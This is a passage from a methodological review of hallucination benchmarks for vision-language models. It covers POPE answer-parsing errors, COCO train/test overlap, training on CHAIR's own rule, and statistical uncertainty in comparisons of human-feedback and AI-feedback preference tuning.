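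Yin, Si and Wang conclude that the rule accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain. Their conclusion holds for the popular and adversarial questions about GQA images, where the rule accounts for 1.3 of 1.4 points and 1.2 of 1.3 points, respectively. On COCO's random questions, it accounts for only 1.8 of 4.2 points.

Much of the rest may come from VCD shifting answers towards "yes". The noisy image hides objects, so the model tends to answer "no" when shown it, and subtracting the scores from that image favours "yes". VCD raised the yes rate on COCO's random questions from 39.8% to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%. Greedy decoding does about as well as VCD on the random and popular questions and better on the adversarial ones.

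### A script that reads "no" as "yes"

Two teams that use the same decoding method may still read the answers differently. One may search the generated text for "yes" or "no", while the other compares the scores that the model gives to the two words as its first token. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, October 2026) shows how comparing scores can go wrong.

A tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a preceding space, and for its capitalized and lowercase forms, so "yes" and "no" have four entries each. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the answer that follows takes the form with a space. On all 9,000 POPE questions, the model's first token was "Yes" or "No", capitalized and with a preceding space.

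Jayakumar and Thilak examined a rule that compares the scores of the lowercase entries without a space, "yes" and "no". The model never output either entry, so the higher-scoring one need not match the answer it gave. On the adversarial questions, the rule counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers (56%) as yes, but it never counted a "Yes" as no.

The next table compares this rule with one that checks all eight entries and uses the model's actual answer. Arrows point from the correct reading to the faulty one, and the accuracies are calculated from the published counts.

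| POPE version | "No" answers read as yes | Yes rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 41.1% → 64.4% | 88.3% → 81.7% | 87.1% → 84.0% |
| Popular | 48% | 43.4% → 70.7% | 86.0% → 75.4% | 85.0% → 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 56% | 45.2% → 76.0% | 83.1% → 69.9% | 82.2% → 76.1% |

The misreading turned 660 of the 924 affected answers from correct to wrong and the other 264 from wrong to correct. Accuracy on the adversarial questions fell by 13 points but F1 by only 6, because F1 is biased towards yes answers. The misreading mostly looks like a change in the model's criterion, which moves from 0.19 to −0.95, but the apparent sensitivity $d'$ also falls, from 1.95 to 1.58.

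Nobody knows how many published results contain this mistake. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that test LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial questions, and none states its rule for reading the answers. The papers' baseline F1 scores range from 73.5% to 82.1%, and five of the six report gains smaller than the 6.1 points that the reading rule alone can produce. Those gains could still be real, since a paper that applies the same rule to its baseline and its own method can still make a fair comparison. Jayakumar and Thilak declined to calculate corrected gains because they ran the model in a compressed 4-bit format that other teams may not have used.

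A low F1 isn't enough to identify the cause. The VCD baseline, which used sampling, has an adversarial F1 of 77.6%, close to the 76.1% from the faulty rule. But its precision and recall imply a yes rate of about 44%, compared with 76% under the faulty rule. Reporting the yes rate would make this kind of mistake much easier to notice.

A list of tokens that works for one model can fail completely for another. When Jayakumar and Thilak used LLaVA-1.5's eight entries on Qwen2-VL and a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral, F1 was zero, because those models have different vocabularies. Looking up the entries in each model's own tokenizer gave F1 scores between 80% and 92% for all five models they tested. Searching the generated text gave the same results for four of them. For InstructBLIP, it gave 66.7%, the score for always answering yes, because the script found its first "yes" or "no" in the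 wrong part of the text.

The format of the conversation around the question also matters. On 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6 had an F1 of 87.2% with LLaVA-1.5's prompt format and 86.2% with its own. The scores are similar, but the model answered yes to 54.6% of the questions with the first format and 41.4% with the second. Those figures imply that false yes answers fell from 45 to 10 on the 250 questions whose correct answer was no.

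### Do scores survive a repeat or a rewording?

In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan and colleagues ran the same two checks on other benchmarks as on MMHal-Bench. They correlated each benchmark's scores with scores from a repeat run and from reworded prompts. They used synonymous wording for caption prompts and open-ended questions, and negated the yes/no questions, which reversed the correct answers.

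| Benchmark | Task | Correlation when repeated | Correlation when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| AMBER | Yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| AMBER | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| MMHal-Bench | Open-ended questions | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GAVIE | Open-ended questions | 0.91 | 0.91 |

OpenCHAIR is a version of CHAIR without a fixed list of objects, and GAVIE uses a language model to score answers. InternLM-XComposer came second in one run and outside the top five in the other, even though GAVIE's correlation was 0.91.

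POPE scores from different papers aren't necessarily comparable, even though the benchmark is almost perfectly repeatable. Random variation from sampling mostly averages out over thousands of questions, so a sampled baseline can get almost the same score in every run and still score 3.5 points below the greedy one.

The yes/no benchmarks did worst with reworded questions. When POPE's questions were negated, Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and its yes rate fell from 32.5% to 2.1%. A consistent model would have said yes to 67.5% of the negated questions. Yan and colleagues attribute such results to models' tendency to favour one answer. However, a model may correctly detect that a picture contains no dog and still answer incorrectly when asked whether there is no dog. The 0.36 therefore partly reflects trouble with negation and probably exaggerates POPE's weakness with its normal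 questions.

Even a trivial rewording of the prompt changed caption length and hallucination scores. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", captions from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. Otter's captions grew from 47 to 63 words, and its score rose from 10.2% to 12.8%.

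### What a preference-tuning paper should state

For its scores to be comparable with others, a paper needs to give at least these details:

- the exact versions of the base and tuned models, and whether they ran in a compressed format
- the full prompt, including the conversation format around it
- the decoding method, with the temperature for sampling or the number of beams for beam search
- the token limit, the average length of the captions and the share that reached the limit
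- the identifiers of the images, if the test uses a random draw
- the rule for reading yes/no answers, the yes rate and the number of answers that fit neither word
- which baseline scores come from the team's own runs and which from other papers

Releasing the individual answers would help too, since other researchers could rescore them. Yin, Si and Wang also recommend reporting how many correct answers a method turns into wrong ones, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

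The safest way to compare models is to run the base model and every tuned model through the same code. *HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shared platform for this purpose because earlier studies had used different settings and metrics. Even then, the result may hold only for the settings chosen. Xing and colleagues' 3.2-point gain, for example, shrank to 0.8 points with beam search. A paper on preference tuning should therefore report caption results for at least two token limits and two prompts, and use greedy decoding for yes/no questions.

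## Were the test images seen in training?

Even when two models run with the same prompts and settings, one may have had training that resembles the test more closely. CHAIR, Object HalBench and POPE all use COCO photographs, and so does much of the training data. There are four kinds of overlap:

- **The same images.** A photograph in the test was also in the training data.
- **The same kind of images.** The photographs differ, but they show similar everyday scenes.
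- **The same list of objects.** The training feedback covers COCO's 80 classes, which are also the only ones the test counts.
- **The same scoring rule.** Training rewards a response for the score that the test will later calculate.

A model can memorize the answer for a test image only if that image was in its training data. A model trained on photos of kitchens and streets may really get better at describing them, but its score on a test of similar photos will then overstate how much it has improved on X-rays or charts.

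### COCO's two sets of splits

COCO has divided its annotated photographs into training and validation sets more than once. In the announcement of its 2017 challenge, COCO (2017) mentions that these sets "are arranged differently" from before. Voxel51's *COCO 2014* and *COCO 2017*, two pages of documentation for dataset software, confirm that both releases use the same images and give the counts:

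| Release | Training images | Validation images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 82,783 | 40,504 | 123,287 |
| 2017 | 118,287 | 5,000 | 123,287 |

The 2017 validation set contains only 5,000 images, so at least 35,504 of the 40,504 validation images from 2014 (88%) must be in the 2017 training set. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) places the whole 2014 validation set in the 2017 training set, which is possible but does not follow from these counts.

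POPE's 500 images come from the 2014 validation set. If they had been drawn at random, at least 438 of them, on average, would be in the 2017 training set. POPE uses photographs with several objects, so the real number may differ somewhat, but a model trained on all the 2017 training images has probably seen most of the test images.

Using training and validation sets from the same release avoids most of this problem, but Ramos and colleagues still found near-identical training images for 3% of the 2017 validation set. These often showed the same person or object in another pose.

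### Which images did the preference datasets use?

The table combines an overview by Amirloo and colleagues with the papers' own descriptions.

| Data | Labeller | Images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | People | COCO |
| RLHF-V | People | UniMM-Chat, an instruction dataset; later versions are more varied |
| POVID | None; GPT-4V added errors | COCO |
| VLFeedback (Silkie) | GPT-4V | Nine datasets, with images from COCO, Visual Genome, LAION-5B and elsewhere |
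| HA-DPO | GPT-4 with human annotations | Visual Genome |
| RLAIF-V | Open models | COCO and six other sources, including films, landmarks and images with text |

"COCO" in this table could mean either release and either split, so a dataset with that label doesn't necessarily contain test images. Visual Genome may also contain test images, because its creators took their photographs from COCO's wider pool.

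The same uncertainty applies to LLaVA's instruction data, which *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) describes as using COCO 2014 images. If those images all came from the 2014 training set, none are in POPE. COCO photographs have identification numbers, so comparing file lists would show whether any images overlap. For its own CHAIR test, the same paper used 5,000 images from the 2014 training set that were not in its training data. This rules out shared images, but the kinds of scenes and the object list are still the same.

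The sources do not suggest that training on COCO images consistently gives either human or AI feedback an advantage. LLaVA-RLHF and POVID took all their preference images from COCO, yet on Object HalBench they describe objects that aren't in the image far more often than RLHF-V and the smaller RLAIF-V model, which used other or more varied images.

The object list may have helped LLaVA-RLHF more than RLAIF-V. During reinforcement learning, LLaVA-RLHF's reward model was given COCO's human-written captions, and CHAIR takes part of its ground truth from the same kind of captions. RLAIF-V's labeller had no fixed list of objects. But LLaVA's instruction data also came from COCO's captions and object annotations, so every model tuned from LLaVA has had some exposure to COCO's vocabulary.

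### How much could a seen image help?

Ramos and colleagues measured how having test images in the training data affects classification, where a model names the main object in a photograph. One model was trained on about 400 million web images. It correctly classified 67.7% of the test images that had a near-identical copy in its training data, compared with 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. Some of that difference may arise because images with many copies on the web tend to be easier to classify.

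A second experiment gives stronger evidence that models memorize images. A classifier was trained on labelled photographs, 789 of which also appeared in the test. For 778 of these, the training label differed from the test label, and the classifier got only 29% of them right, compared with 80% on the whole test. Training on a test image can therefore lower a score if the image was mislabelled in the training data. By analogy, if a training caption mentions a chair that isn't in the image, a vision-language model might also mention the chair in the test.

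For preference tuning, it matters when the model saw the image. If the base model saw it during instruction tuning, both the base and tuned models benefit, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that advantage. An image that appears only in the preference pairs can help only the tuned model.

Preference datasets are often too small for memorized test images to explain a large gain. If each of RLAIF-V's 16,000 prompts used a different COCO image, drawn evenly from the 123,287 in the table of splits, the prompts would include about 13% of any COCO test set, or 39 of Object HalBench's 300 images. If the tuned model described those 39 perfectly and the rest no better than before, the hallucination rate would fall by about 13%. The actual reduction was 80.7%, and COCO was one of RLAIF-V's seven image sources. Memorized preference images could explain most of that reduction only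 if the training data contained an unusually large share of the test images.

Estimates of overlap also depend on what counts as the same image. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared general benchmarks with common training sets and found overlap rates as high as 84%. It counted two images as overlapping when their CLIP similarity reached 0.9, while Ramos and colleagues required 0.95 for near-identical images and 0.98 for identical ones. The lower threshold probably also matched different photographs that looked similar.

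### CHAIR-DPO: training on the test's own rule

CHAIR-DPO is the clearest case of training on the list and scoring rule of a test. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, made its preference pairs in four steps:

1. The model writes two responses to an image and prompt from LLaVA's instruction data.
2. An object detector lists which of COCO's classes are in the image.
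3. A script uses CHAIR's own synonym list to find the objects in each response and calculates the response's CHAIRi.
4. The response with the lower CHAIRi becomes the preferred one. Ties drop out, which removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

They also used CHAIRi on 500 held-out examples to choose the final version of the model. The detector stands in for the test's human annotations, so the model learns which words can hurt its score but not the exact annotations.

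Take the photograph of two dogs asleep to the left of a sofa, with no ball or lamp in sight. Suppose the model writes these responses:

- "Two dogs are asleep to the left of a sofa, beside a red ball."
- "Three dogs are asleep to the right of a sofa, beside a lamp."

If the detector finds the dogs and the sofa, the first response has a CHAIRi of 1/3 because of the ball. The second has a CHAIRi of zero because lamp is not a COCO class and CHAIR does not measure errors in number or position. CHAIR-DPO would label the second response as preferred, although it contains three errors and the first contains one.

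Compagnoni and colleagues chose this rule mainly for its simplicity. Human annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and many other methods rely on proprietary models or complicated pipelines. CHAIR-DPO needs only the model itself, a ready-made detector and a well-known formula. These are good reasons to use CHAIR for training, but doing so makes it less useful as an independent test of the result.

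The table shows the version of CHAIR-DPO that is least constrained to stay close to the base model ($\beta=0.2$). Of the three tests, only AMBER uses images from outside COCO's annotated sets.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CHAIRs | 50.6% | 14.4% | 72% |
| COCO captions, CHAIRi | 13.9% | 3.6% | 74% |
| Object HalBench, per response | 47.4% | 8.6% | 82% |
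| Object HalBench, per mention | 25.6% | 4.6% | 82% |
| AMBER, responses with an invented object | 35.0% | 14.7% | 58% |
| AMBER, CHAIR | 7.6% | 3.0% | 61% |

The improvement is smaller on AMBER but still large, so the gains are not limited to the COCO tests. As on COCO, some of the improvement comes with more missed objects. AMBER's longer object list also includes everyday objects covered by COCO, and scoring those separately from the rest would show how well the training generalizes to new classes.

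### Gains inside and outside COCO

The main results table in the RLAIF-V paper by Yu and colleagues allows a wider comparison. Object HalBench uses COCO images, MMHal-Bench uses OpenImages images, and the human-rated MHumanEval mixes examples from both. The figures below are relative reductions in the share of responses with a hallucination, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | MHumanEval |
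|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B | 81% | 49% | 34% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 77% | 12% | 32% |
| Silkie | 33% | 16% | 11% |
| HA-DPO | 27% | 5% | 20% |
| POVID | 12% | 11% | −1% |

Four of the five models improved far more on the COCO test than on MMHal-Bench, as expected if overlap with COCO inflated their gains. The exception, POVID, improved about equally on both tests even though all its preference images came from COCO. The table has no base model for LLaVA-RLHF or RLHF-V, so it does not show whether human feedback produces the same pattern.

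The pattern could also have causes other than overlap. Object HalBench counts only invented objects, which a model can reduce by naming fewer objects. MMHal-Bench also covers numbers, positions and reasoning, which may be harder to improve. Its text-only judge may also mark true details as hallucinations, which would limit how far the measured rate can fall.

The training and test prompts may also overlap. Yu and colleagues trained RLAIF-V partly on description prompts from the RLHF-V paper, which also introduced Object HalBench and its eight prompts. RLAIF-V may therefore have been trained on the test's task, even if its training data included none of the test's photographs.

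Hallucination rates can differ greatly depending on what a test counts, even when the images come from the same source. People found hallucinations of some kind in 62% of RLHF-V's descriptions of COCO images, about five times the rate of invented objects on Object HalBench.

Lee's experiments in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* offer a closer comparison, because both tests count objects in captions. RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi by 76% on COCO and AMBER's CHAIR score by 60%. For CHAIR-DPO, the reductions were 73% and 59%. Most of the gain remained for both models when the images and object list changed. The gain shrank by about the same amount for both, although only CHAIR-DPO had trained directly on COCO's list and CHAIR's rule. Something else about the two tests, such as their different ways of averaging, may explain much of the shrinkage.

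### Tests with new images

A more direct check uses images that no model could have seen. *ODE* (Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) compared three sets of images with similar combinations of objects: COCO photographs from POPE, recent photographs from the internet, and pictures made by an image generator. Models did best on the COCO photographs and performed similarly on the other two sets. Tu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the COCO photographs in training. The comparison does not prove this, because internet photographs can differ from COCO photographs in other ways, such as composition or the size of the objects.

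They also built an open-set test, meaning one that can keep producing new examples. Their software picks pairs of objects from AMBER's list, ranging from common combinations to ones that never occur together in existing data. An image generator draws each pair, and a detector discards any picture where it can't find the requested objects. The published version has 808 images.

LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score was 7.7% on AMBER and 38.9% on the generated images with common pairs. Memorization probably doesn't explain most of this fivefold increase, since AMBER's creators chose images whose annotations were not public. A more likely explanation is that the answer key is incomplete, because each generated image starts from only two main objects and the generator may add others that the key does not list. If a caption names both main objects and three unlisted objects that are really in the image, its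 CHAIR score is 60% even though it contains no hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5's object coverage also rose, from 50.4% to 77.7%, as one would expect with a shorter list. Its accuracy on yes/no questions about objects hardly changed (71.0% and 69.5%).

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) altered existing test examples instead. Adding distractions to the images and misleading or irrelevant text to the prompts made the models hallucinate more. But the average prompt length rose from 122 to 2,042, so the altered test was also much harder, and a model that had never seen the original examples might have done worse too.

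The ODE study tested eight models, but none of the models tuned from LLaVA-1.5 with human or AI feedback. To measure how much overlap contributes to the tuned models' gains, researchers could sort COCO test images by whether they appear in each model's preference data, then compare the model's improvement over its base on seen and unseen images. Repeating the test on new photographs of the same 80 classes, annotated in the same way, would show how much of the improvement depends on the kind of images in COCO.

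## How large must a difference be to count?

A model's score would depend partly on chance even with new images, a fixed prompt and a perfect judge, because a different set of images would include a few easier or harder ones. In the RLHF-V paper, for example, Yu and colleagues concluded that training with cropped images made their model hallucinate more. Its hallucination rate on MHumanEval, where people rate 146 responses, was 59.6% with cropping and 55.5% without, a difference of only 6 responses.

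### The sampling error of each test

The standard error (SE) measures how much a score typically varies from one random set of test items to another. For a rate $p$ on $n$ independent items, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For RLHF-V's 55.5% on 146 responses, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the interval runs from about 47% to 64%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

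A difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the models answer separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$. The last column of the table shows how far apart two models near the example rate must be before the interval for their difference excludes zero.

| Test | Items | Example rate | 95% interval | Difference needed |
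|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 96 answers | 52% | ±10.0 points | 14 points |
| MHumanEval | 146 responses | 55.5% | ±8.1 | 11 |
| Object HalBench | 300 images | 50% | ±5.7 | 8 |
| Object HalBench | 300 images | 12.2% | ±3.7 | 5 |
| CHAIRs | 500 captions | 50% | ±4.4 | 6 |
| AMBER, captions with an invented object | 1,004 captions | 30% | ±2.8 | 4 |

The figures for Object HalBench assume one description per image. The name can also refer to different tests. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses it for a test on 500 random COCO images with a single prompt and exact word matching.

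MMHal-Bench's average rating is just as imprecise. If half of the answers got a 1 and half got a 5, the interval would be about 0.4 points either way on the six-point scale. A model can also get different averages on the same questions. Amirloo and colleagues list untuned LLaVA-1.6-7B at 2.95 in one table and 3.06 in another.

### Which gaps between human and AI feedback are clear?

The next table applies the formula to rates from the RLHF-V and RLAIF-V papers. A positive difference means the model trained on AI feedback hallucinated less.

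| Test | Human feedback | AI feedback | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | LLaVA-RLHF, 38.1% | RLAIF-V 7B, 10.5% | 27.6 points | 21.1 to 34.1 |
| Object HalBench | RLHF-V, 12.2% | RLAIF-V 7B, 10.5% | 1.7 | −3.4 to 6.8 |
| MHumanEval | RLHF-V, 55.5% | RLAIF-V 7B, 44.5% | 11.0 | −0.4 to 22.4 |
| MHumanEval | RLHF-V, 55.5% | RLAIF-V 12B, 35.6% | 19.9 | 8.7 to 31.1 |
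| MHumanEval | RLHF-V, 55.5% | Silkie, 54.1% | 1.4 | −10.0 to 12.8 |
| MMHal-Bench (GPT-4 as judge) | RLHF-V, 51.0% | Silkie, 32.3% | 18.7 | 5.0 to 32.4 |

On Object HalBench, the smaller RLAIF-V model's lead over RLHF-V could easily be chance. Its lead on MHumanEval is borderline. The interval for the difference includes zero, but most of it lies well above zero, so the result does not show that the two models are equally good.

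These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which items happen to be in the test. Silkie's lead on MMHal-Bench is too large to be explained by that uncertainty, but much of it probably comes from GPT-4 grading Qwen-VL models leniently. Adding more questions would narrow the interval without removing that bias.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

The formula for separate sets of questions usually overstates the uncertainty, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired test accounts for this by using only the questions on which the models' results differ.

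Take Kong and colleagues' result for MM-Eureka, whose hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 54.2% to 40.6% after tuning. That is a drop from 52 faulty answers to 39. Treated as separate samples, the reduction is 13.5 points with an interval of 14.0 either way, so it just fails to exclude zero. The published rates do not show which questions changed. Here are two invented possibilities with the same totals:

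| | Similar mistakes | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions hallucinate | 36 | 21 |
| Only the base model does | 16 | 31 |
| Only the tuned model does | 3 | 18 |
| Neither does | 41 | 26 |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 5.1 to 22.0 points | −0.5 to 27.6 points |

If $b$ is the number of questions on which only the base model hallucinates and $c$ the number on which only the tuned model does, the paired standard error is

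$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the first case, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{19-13^2/96}\,/\,96$, or 4.3 points, compared with 7.1 points without pairing. We can also treat the 19 changed answers as coin tosses. If tuning made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 3 would happen about 0.4% of the time. In the second case, pairing does not reduce the standard error, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 18 would happen about 9% of the time.

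A base model and its tuned version probably make similar mistakes, so the first case is more realistic, but a reader needs the models' individual answers to check this. An error bar beside each model's score is not enough, because the uncertainty of a difference depends on the pair of models, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out.

### Resampling the images

CHAIRi pools object mentions from captions of different lengths, so the simple formula does not apply. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee used a bootstrap instead:

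1. Draw 500 images at random from the 500 test images, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate each model's CHAIRi on the drawn images, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Every draw uses the same images for all models, so this comparison is also paired. RLAIF-V reduced CHAIRi by 0.5 points more than CHAIR-DPO, but the interval, from −0.6 to 1.6, includes zero, so their ranking on the usual measure is uncertain. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's advantage was 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.4.

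*Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) shows why comparing two separate intervals by eye is a mistake. An intervention inside a model lowered CHAIRi from 10.3% (8.8 to 11.8) to 7.1% (5.0 to 9.6). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the reduction runs from 0.8 to 5.4 points, which excludes zero.

Whether an interval barely includes zero also shouldn't matter much. For CSR's gain at equal recall, Lee first found an interval from −0.03 to 2.75. When the base model processed 16 images at a time instead of 32, tiny rounding differences changed some captions, and the interval became 0.16 to 2.82.

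### Why POPE has fewer than 9,000 questions' worth of information

*ESC* (2026) and *Grounded or Guessing?* both count 9,000 questions in POPE. If these were all independent, an accuracy of 87% would have an interval of ±0.7 points. However, POPE's three versions share the same 1,500 yes questions. A model that uses greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, so the repeats add no information.

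The repeats matter a lot because many models make most of their mistakes on yes questions. In Lee's results, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 79% of the yes questions correctly and about 95% of the no questions. Counting each yes question once gives

$$\text{SE}=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{0.79\times0.21}{1500}+\frac{0.95\times0.05}{4500}}\approx0.55\text{ points},$$

or an interval of 1.1 points either way. About 90% of the variance comes from the 1,500 yes questions.

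The questions also come from only 500 photographs, and a dark or cluttered photograph can cause several mistakes at once. Miller corrects for such clusters by taking into account whether the scores within each one rise and fall together. For a test with many questions, the correction amounts to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k}D_k^2}.$$

$D_k$ is the sum, over all questions about image $k$, of each question's score minus the overall average. If a model tends to get questions about the same image right or wrong together, these differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one and 3.05 on the other. In the extreme case on POPE, a model would get either every question about an image right or every one wrong.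 The test would then have only 500 independent items, and the interval would extend 3.0 points either way.

Resampling whole images deals with both problems, since it keeps all the questions about an image together, including the repeats. Lee did this for POPE. *Where Hallucinations Live* resampled images for CHAIR but individual questions for POPE and AMBER, so its intervals for those two may be too narrow. In AMBER, many questions share an image, with 14,216 yes/no questions for only 1,004 images.

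### Training the same recipe twice

All these intervals treat the trained models as fixed. They can show that one model beats another, but a claim about human or AI feedback is about the training recipe. Repeating a recipe with a different random seed produces a different model, because the seed changes details such as the order of the training data.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed for a text model, keeping the benchmark and greedy decoding fixed, and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling variance. *CaveBench* (2026) trained two models with each of two preference-tuning methods, KTO and SimPO, and tested them on physical reasoning. The two KTO models scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 questions about four events, a difference of 13 answers. The two SimPO models tied at 57.2% over the whole test but differed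 by 2 points on the four-event questions, so a pooled score can hide variation between runs.

Other experiments found less variation. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), text models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) also used three seeds for a small text model. The model's hallucination rate was 41.3% ± 0.7 with ordinary DPO and 29.2% ± 0.4 with the new method. This difference is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

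The variation between seeds also depends on what the seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained LLaVA-type models with three seeds, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points. Because of how the training code worked, the seed changed the initial weights but not the order of the data, so the paper treats these figures as a lower bound.

The closest evidence for hallucination tests comes from *DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods and four seeds each. It mostly used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, not preference pairs. The standard deviation of POPE scores across seeds was 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on the method. If it is also 0.7 for preference tuning, single runs of two recipes must differ by about 2 points for the seed to be an unlikely explanation. Most of Amirloo and colleagues'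 tuned models scored between 86% and 88% on POPE, so new seeds could reorder many of them.

Repeated runs also lead to more modest claims. DEEPO averaged 85.8% on POPE, compared with 85.0% for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. It was ahead for three of the four seeds, but the paired interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 1.4 points. A paper with one run of each method might have reported a clear win, or a loss. The main tables in the RLHF-V paper give one number per model and test. So does the main table in *PEA-DPO* (2026), even for MMHal-Bench, which has only 96 questions.

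### Choosing the best run on the test

Researchers usually try several training settings, and choosing the one with the best test score makes chance variation look like a gain. In an appendix, Amirloo and colleagues describe searching over four learning rates, three learning rates for the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, three training lengths and three batch sizes. For DPO they also tried four values of $\beta$, which makes 432 possible combinations, though they do not say how many they ran. They "reported the best results for each method", and the appendix mentions no separate data for choosing settings, so they apparently chose them using the benchmarks in their tables.

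If ten training settings are equally good and their POPE scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.1 points too high on average. The base model has no training settings to choose from, so its score isn't inflated this way, and comparing it with the best tuned model exaggerates the benefit of tuning. When two methods are compared after equally large searches, the inflation roughly cancels.

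Testing on many benchmarks has a similar effect. If two models are equally good, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight independent benchmarks will produce a 95% interval that excludes zero. Lee's intervals do not correct for this either.

The remedy is to make the choices on one set of images and report results on another, as Compagnoni and colleagues did for CHAIR-DPO. Lee, who studied restoring missing objects to captions, went further and fixed both the thresholds and the criterion for success before generating any captions for the second set of 500 images. Lee also lists the comparisons added after seeing those results. These added comparisons deserve less confidence than the planned one.

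## What did the published comparisons leave unmatched?

On Object HalBench, RLAIF-V 7B leads LLaVA-RLHF by 27.6 points, far more than chance could produce, but the two models differ in many ways besides the labeller. Both scores come from the main results table of the RLAIF-V paper, which compares two models trained on human feedback with several trained on AI feedback. Apart from the scores, the table lists only each model's size and feedback source. The next table adds other conditions from the models' original papers.

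| Condition | LLaVA-RLHF | RLHF-V | Silkie | RLAIF-V 7B | RLAIF-V 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Crowdworkers, through a 13B reward model | Annotators | GPT-4V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | OmniLMM 12B, the base itself |
| Base model | LLaVA, retrained | Muffin | Qwen-VL-Chat | LLaVA-1.5 | OmniLMM |
| Size in the RLAIF-V table | 13B | 13B | 10B | 7B | 12B |
| Language model | Vicuna 1.5, 13B | Vicuna 1.0, 13B | Qwen, 7B | Vicuna, 7B | Not given |
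| Image resolution | 336 pixels | 448 pixels | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Instruction examples behind the base | 98,000 | 1.1 million | Over 50 million | 665,000 | Not given |
| Extra supervised data | 122,000 examples | VQAv2 | None | None | None |
| Preference pairs | 10,000 | 1,400 | Up to 480,000 | Up to 32,000 | Up to 32,000 |
| Algorithm | PPO | Dense DPO | DPO | DPO | DPO |
| Rounds of labelling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
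| Passes over the training data | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 per round | 4 per round |
| Hours on one A100 chip | Not given | Under 8 | Up to 480 | 432 | 464 |

RLHF-V and RLAIF-V 7B score nearly the same on Object HalBench (12.2% and 10.5%), but they differ in every row for which both have an entry. Even the model sizes aren't counted the same way. Li and colleagues describe Silkie's base as a 7B model, while the RLAIF-V table lists Silkie as 10B, probably because it includes the 1.9-billion-parameter image encoder. The LLaVA sizes count only the language model.

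### Which side do the differences favour?

Some of these differences put AI feedback at a disadvantage. RLAIF-V 7B beat LLaVA-RLHF even though its language model was about half the size, so model size cannot explain the lead and may have reduced it.

In *DAMA*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much model size can matter. They tuned the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary DPO on the same 22,000 pairs, released by the RLAIF-V team. Before tuning, their hallucination rates on Object HalBench were similar (52.2% for 7B and 50.0% for 13B). Afterwards the rates were 21.7% and 15.5%. With the usual 300 images, chance could barely explain that 6-point difference, but it is more than three times RLAIF-V 7B's lead over RLHF-V.

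Other differences favoured AI feedback. RLAIF-V 7B had many more preference pairs than RLHF-V, four rounds of labelling instead of one, and at least 50 times the computing time. About nine-tenths of that time went into producing and checking responses. The comparison of computing time is uneven, though, because it leaves out the annotators' work for RLHF-V and GPT-4V's computation for Silkie.

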